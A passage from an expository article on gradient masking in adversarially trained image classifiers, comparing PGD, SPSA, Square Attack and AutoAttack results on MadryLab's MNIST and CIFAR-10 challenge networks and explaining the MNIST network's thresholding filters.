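Gradient clipping trains a network normally but limits the size of the weight updates. PGD lowered that network's accuracy by almost 30 points more than SPSA did, so this comparison with a black-box attack showed no sign of gradient masking, yet AutoAttack fooled the network on every image. On Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, PGD and SPSA were within half a point of each other, while AutoAttack did far more damage than either. Another sign from the list, a small drop in accuracy when ε is doubled, was more useful for these two defences. Doubling ε lowered accuracy under PGD by only 3.5 points for Adversarial Interpolation and 6 for Feature Scatter, compared with 21.5 points for a network that Gomes trained with PGD at an ε of 8.

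### How the choice of white-box attack changes the result

Any comparison of transfer and white-box attacks is between two particular attacks, and on the secret MNIST network, which one is stronger depends on the white-box attack used. AdvGAN, the winning transfer entry, left the network with 92.76% accuracy. The white-box figures below are the reference entries that Madry and colleagues posted in November 2017.

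| White-box attack | Accuracy left | AdvGAN's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM (cross-entropy) | 96.36% | 3.60 points |
| 100-step PGD (CW loss), one run | 93.04% | 0.28 points |
| 100-step PGD (cross-entropy), one run | 92.52% | −0.24 points |
| 100-step PGD (cross-entropy), 50 restarts | 89.62% | −3.14 points |

Testing only FGSM would show a clear warning sign of gradient masking. With one run of PGD, the white-box and transfer attacks nearly tie, and which is stronger depends on the loss function. The warning sign disappears only when PGD is run with restarts.

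AdvGAN beats FGSM partly because it is a more elaborate attack, but FGSM also did better when transferred than when run directly on the target. With the CW loss, it left the secret network with 96.40% accuracy when it used that network's own gradient, and 94.36% when Florian Tramèr transferred it from a network with a different architecture. So for a single large step, another network's gradient was more effective than the target's own.

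Restarts can also hide gradient masking. If the gradients lead to an adversarial example from only a few starting points, enough runs will include one of those points, and the white-box attack will beat the transfer attack even though most of its runs failed. The drop in accuracy from one run to many is therefore also informative, and here it was 2.9 points.

In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018), Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues trained their own MNIST networks and attacked them on 1,000 test images at the challenge's ε of 0.3. They trained one network with logit squeezing, which penalizes large output scores, and another with PGD adversarial training.

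| Attack | Logit squeezing | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| SPSA | 54.1% | 92.9% |
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01, one run | 70.6% | 95.2% |
| PGD, 200 steps of about 0.2, one run | 39.0% | 92.7% |
| PGD, 200 steps of about 0.2, 10,000 restarts | 5.0% | 88.0% |

SPSA did better than the standard 40-step PGD attack on both networks, which would count as a warning of gradient masking for each. With larger steps, PGD did better than SPSA on both, which would suggest no masking. But the logit-squeezing network's accuracy could still fall another 34 points, while the PGD-trained network's fell only 4.7. The black-box comparison therefore didn't distinguish a network with almost no robustness from one with a great deal. Mosbach and colleagues recommend searching over step sizes and numbers of steps, and using many restarts, before trusting a PGD result.

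### Measuring masking directly

Gomes tried to avoid depending on strong attacks by measuring how well a network's gradients guide an attacker. The two measures that worked best use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes to an image point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The first compares the change FGSM makes with the change PGD makes, and a low value means that the initial gradient was a poor guide to where PGD ended up. The second, PGD collinearity, compares PGD's change after each step with its change after the next and averages the results. A low value means that PGD kept changing direction.

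The similarity score between FGSM and PGD was 0.72 for a network trained on PGD examples, 0.07 for one trained on FGSM examples with an ε of 16, and 0.12 for the gradient-clipping network. Among eleven published defences, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter had the lowest scores, at 0.45 and 0.48, while the others scored between 0.65 and 0.77. The measure therefore identified all three networks that the comparison between PGD and SPSA had missed.

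However, a low score means little unless the network also appears to resist some attack. It shows that the loss curves sharply around the image, which happens in networks with and without masking. An undefended network scored 0.06, about the same as the FGSM-trained one, although PGD fools undefended networks easily. Gomes adds that scores vary with the architecture, so they must be compared with a baseline from a robust network of the same design. The tests covered only CIFAR-10, so they provide no baseline for a small MNIST network.

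No standard attack has replaced this kind of investigation either. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), which Mądry co-wrote, broke thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried attacks tailored to them. It concluded that such attacks cannot be automated and need careful tuning for each defence.

### The 2018 verdict on Mądry's method

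Athalye and colleagues examined MadryLab's training method in 2018 and wrote that they believed it "does not cause obfuscated gradients", which supports the view that the lab's networks are free of masking. They believed this because their own gradient attacks succeeded on some images but did not push accuracy below what Mądry and colleagues had claimed, and because the original evaluation had tested for all five warning signs. Their summary lists 47% robust accuracy for the method on CIFAR-10.

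The verdict is narrower than it sounds, because Athalye and colleagues did not count masking that a network learns in training as "obfuscated gradients". Their second reason still offers some evidence against learned masking, since the five tests can detect it. The choice of dataset limits the verdict more, because when a defence claimed robustness on MNIST and another dataset, they evaluated it only on the larger one. For Mądry's method, they therefore attacked the CIFAR-10 classifier and did not test the MNIST classifier.

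## Do the two challenge networks mask their gradients?

On the CIFAR-10 network, gradient-based attacks find nearly every adversarial example that other attacks find, so there is little sign of masking. On the MNIST network, a search that uses no gradients beats ordinary gradient-based attacks by about two percentage points. White-box attacks that use more computation close that gap, but a much wider gap appears when the attacker may concentrate the change on a few pixels.

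### Square Attack

A good test for masking needs an attack that doesn't use gradients but is strong enough to compete with attacks that do. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, built one from random search, an optimization method that dates from 1963. It is a score-based query attack, and it tries to lower the same margin as the CW loss does, between the network's score for the right label and its highest score for a wrong one. When the margin falls below zero, the network misclassifies the image. The attack starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each brighter or darker by the full ε at random. It then repeats three steps:

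1. Choose a square patch at a random position, and choose at random whether to brighten or darken it.
2. Move every pixel in the patch to its original value plus ε, or minus ε, without leaving the valid range of brightness.
3. Query the network, keep the change if the margin fell, and undo it otherwise.

The patches shrink on a fixed schedule, from 25 pixels a side to 3 on a 28-by-28 MNIST image with AutoAttack's settings. The attack keeps pixels at the edge of the allowed range because successful perturbations usually lie there. Square patches suit convolutional networks, whose filters process small square windows, because a square contains more complete windows than any other shape with the same number of pixels. Against an undefended ImageNet network, the attack needed 73 queries on average with square patches and 339 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels.

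### AutoAttack

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) combined Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks to form AutoAttack. AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of the four attacks fools the network, and it uses the same settings for every network.

Two of the gradient-based attacks are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. APGD starts with a step size of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After each halving, it continues from the best point it has found.

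One version maximizes cross-entropy. That loss can fail when a network is almost certain of the right label, because the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The other version uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{s_{\text{wrong}} - s_{\text{right}}}{s_{\text{first}} - s_{\text{third}}}$$

The numerator is the network's highest raw score for a wrong label minus its raw score for the right one. The denominator is its highest score overall minus its third-highest. Multiplying every score by 1,000 leaves the ratio unchanged, so large scores alone cannot mask the gradient. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant, which aims at nine wrong classes in turn. The remaining gradient-based attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, rather than for the change that gives the highest loss within the limit.

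| Attack | Accuracy left, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy left, MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 87.14% | 98.53% |
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.75% | 90.57% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.28% | 90.57% |
| FAB, targeted | 44.75% | 93.69% |
| Square Attack | 53.10% | 88.56% |
| All four combined | 44.04% | 88.50% |

Croce and Hein describe both networks as publicly available but do not say which of MadryLab's released networks they used. They almost certainly used the formerly secret ones, because the clean accuracies match exactly and the earlier results they cite for comparison, 47.04% and 89.62%, were the first entries on the two white-box leaderboards.

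### CIFAR-10: gradients help

Square Attack left the CIFAR-10 network almost nine points more accurate than the best gradient-based attack did. Adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD lowered accuracy by only 0.24 points, so of the 10,000 images, there were at most 24 where Square Attack fooled the network and targeted APGD failed. The gradient-based attacks succeeded on 906 images where Square Attack failed.

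The result also doesn't depend much on how the attacker uses the gradients. Five restarts lowered accuracy under cross-entropy APGD from 44.75% to 44.56%. Ordinary PGD with a fixed step of ε/4 and the same number of steps and restarts left accuracy at 44.83%. If the gradients were misleading, these different versions of the attack would probably give more varied results.

This agrees with the 2018 verdict on the CIFAR-10 classifier, although the estimate of its robust accuracy has fallen from 47% to 44%. That drop is small for the field. AutoAttack lowered the published accuracy by more than 10 points for 13 of the 49 networks without random components that Croce and Hein tested. But robust accuracy of 44% was no longer high by then. The best CIFAR-10 network in their tests, which was trained with additional data, kept 59.53% at the same ε.

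### MNIST: a search without gradients does better

On MNIST the order reverses. The black-box Square Attack alone beat the best gradient-based attack by 2.01 points, and the three gradient-based attacks together broke only six images that it missed. When a black-box attack beats white-box attacks, that is a standard warning sign of gradient masking.

This sign of masking is weaker because the attacks had unequal budgets. Square Attack could make up to 5,000 queries per image, while cross-entropy APGD took 100 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass. But five restarts of APGD still left accuracy at 89.40%, and the same advantage in queries did not help Square Attack on CIFAR-10.

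The pattern also extends beyond MadryLab's network. Square Attack matched or beat every gradient-based attack on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. On CIFAR-10, it was the strongest single attack on only one of 28 networks, a defence whose output changes in sudden jumps.

Weaker black-box attacks had not shown this sign of masking. SignHunter, another score-based attack, left MadryLab's MNIST network with 91.47% accuracy, more than APGD left. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained their own network by MadryLab's method and attacked it on 1,000 images. PGD left 91.1% accuracy and a decision-based attack left 98.5%. A test that compares gradient-based and gradient-free attacks can therefore miss masking if the gradient-free attack is weak.

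### How much of the MNIST robustness is real?

With enough computation, white-box attacks do at least as well as Square Attack, which is black-box. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack with 50 restarts of 20,000 queries, or up to a million queries per image, and reduced accuracy to 88.25%. The best white-box result at the time was 88.13%, and later leaderboard entries reached 88.06% and 88.00%. These four results differ by at most 25 images in 10,000.

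So white-box attacks can find about as many errors as Square Attack does, but a single run of APGD is not enough. It overstates the network's robust accuracy by about 2.6 points compared with the best known attack. Masking is much more severe on the logit-squeezing MNIST network described in the previous section. One run of standard PGD left that network with 70.6% accuracy, and Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced it to 2.6% with one run of Square Attack. By that comparison, masking on MadryLab's network is mild within the perturbation limit it was trained for.

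Agreement among attacks cannot prove that the remaining 88% of images are safe, but a mathematical proof can set a lower limit on a network's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein cite such a proof for a different MNIST network, whose designers trained it with proofs of this kind in mind. The proof guarantees at least 93.32% accuracy at an ε of 0.3, and AutoAttack reduced the network's accuracy to 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies within the 0.64-point range between those figures.

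Square Attack also beat the gradient-based attacks on that network, reducing accuracy to 93.97% compared with their 94.88%. Square Attack can therefore beat gradient-based attacks even when a network's robustness is almost entirely real. The guarantee does not cover MadryLab's network, where the evidence for real robustness is that many different attacks have failed to push accuracy below 88%.

### The thresholding filters

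Mądry and colleagues inspected the weights of the public and secret MNIST networks and found a likely source of both the robustness and the masking. Only 3 of the 32 filters in the first layer are active, and each has a single non-zero weight. Such a filter does not combine neighbouring pixels. It rescales each pixel separately, subtracts a constant and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation known as a ReLU:

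$$\mathrm{ReLU}(ax-b)=\max(0,\;ax-b)$$

The filter's output is zero until the pixel's value x passes a threshold of b/a. Suppose a = 1, b = 0.5, and the attacker may change each pixel by up to 0.3. A pixel at 0.1 can rise to 0.4 at most, so the output stays at zero. The gradient through the filter is also zero, and it accurately reflects real robustness, because no allowed change to the pixel affects the output.

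A pixel at 0.3 can rise to 0.6, where the filter outputs 0.1. But the gradient at 0.3 is zero, so this is a case of gradient masking, in which a gradient-based attack gets no indication that brightening the pixel would change the output.

Random starts help only partly. A random start puts the second pixel above 0.5 one time in six. If an adversarial example needed ten such pixels above 0.5, a random start would put them all there about once in 60 million tries. Square Attack can raise all ten to 0.6 with one bright patch that covers them. This may be why it does so well on MNIST, though neither the Square Attack paper nor the AutoAttack paper tests this explanation directly.

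The secret network's thresholds differ from the one in the example. Tramèr and Boneh report two filters with a threshold of about 0.3 and one with a threshold of about 0.7. With these values, a pixel at 0.1 is a case of masking because its gradient is zero even though it can rise to 0.4 and cross the lower threshold.

Most MNIST pixels, however, are almost pure black or white. A black pixel at 0 can rise only to 0.3, where the filters are still off, and a white pixel at 1 can fall only to 0.7, with the gradient staying informative throughout. Tramèr and Boneh conclude that the loss PGD maximizes is smooth, though flat, within the trained limit. The AutoAttack results suggest that this is nearly, but not entirely, right. The remaining masking could plausibly come from grey pixels at the edges of pen strokes, since they can cross a threshold, unlike the black and white ones.

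If the thresholds provide much of the robustness, it should collapse once ε is large enough to push background pixels past 0.3. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) found such a collapse in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, where they ran a wide range of attacks on a MadryLab MNIST network. The network classified 88% of images correctly at an ε of 0.3, but only half at 0.34.

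To test how much of the effect simple thresholding can achieve, they trained an ordinary network, without adversarial examples, on images with every pixel rounded to black or white. Its accuracy also fell to half at an ε of 0.34, but at 0.3 it was only 64%, well below the 88% of MadryLab's network. When Mądry and colleagues built the learned features into networks by hand and skipped adversarial training, PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

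### Limits on total change

Masking on the MNIST network becomes severe when attacks are limited by L2 size, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With an L2 limit of 2.0, an attacker can change all 784 pixels by 0.07 each, or 16 pixels by 0.5 each. A change of 0.5 takes a background pixel well past the filters' threshold of 0.3. But the filters output zero below that threshold, so when the attack starts, the gradient gives PGD almost no guidance about which pixels to choose.

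Andriushchenko and colleagues compared PGD with the L2 version of Square Attack, which moves part of the permitted change from one patch to another. The table gives the accuracy under each attack.

| L2 limit | PGD, 1 run | PGD, 10 restarts | PGD, 100 restarts | Square Attack, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.4% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| 2.5 | 69.2% | 51.3% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| 3.0 | 57.6% | 29.8% | 12.7% | 0.6% |

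At a limit of 2.0, the network was 43 percentage points more accurate against 100 restarts of PGD than against one run of Square Attack. Some other query-based attacks did no better than PGD. Bandits, which estimates gradients from queries, left the network 80.1% accurate. SignHunter left it 95.9% accurate because it spreads the change evenly over the image, so no background pixel gets close to the threshold.

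Schott and colleagues had already seen the problem at an L2 limit of 1.5. Accuracy was 94% under their transfer attacks, 88% under an iterative gradient attack, and 37% under the Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted labels. The gradient attack was stronger than the transfer attacks, as expected when a network's gradients are useful, so comparing only those two at this limit would not have revealed that the gradients were badly masked. The typical L2 change needed for an error would have suggested masking, because it was smaller with transfer attacks (3.7) than with the iterative gradient attack (4.8). With the Boundary Attack it was 1.4.

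The network has little robustness to L2 attacks. On Tramèr and Boneh's retrained version, accuracy at a limit of 2.0 was 78.1% under PGD, 14.0% under the Boundary Attack, and 11.3% under all their L2 attacks combined, close to the 8.5% of an undefended network. Mądry and colleagues had reported "significant resistance" to L2 attacks, with good accuracy even at 4.5, but they had measured it with PGD. They trained the network only for the per-pixel limit, so its weakness under another limit doesn't mean the training failed, but they were wrong to treat PGD as a reliable test outside that limit.

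Tramèr and Boneh also show that PGD training can favor this kind of masking. They trained another MNIST network against L2 perturbations. It kept 74.7% accuracy under L2 PGD, compared with 78.1% for the network with thresholds, but it kept 81.7% under the Boundary Attack, so its robustness was real. When they trained networks against several kinds of limit at once, the networks again learned thresholds and masked their gradients under L2 attacks. Training on a strong multi-step attack therefore does not guarantee useful gradients.

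A similar test found no such problem on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh capped the sum of the absolute pixel changes and compared a gradient-based attack with the Pointwise Attack, which uses no gradients. On their retrained MNIST network, the gradient-based attack left 66.9% accuracy and the Pointwise Attack left 15.0%. On a wide CIFAR-10 network of MadryLab's design, which they trained at half of MadryLab's ε, the gradient-based attack left 19.4% and the Pointwise Attack left 52.7%. The CIFAR-10 network was vulnerable to changes it had not trained on, but attackers could still use its gradients to find them.
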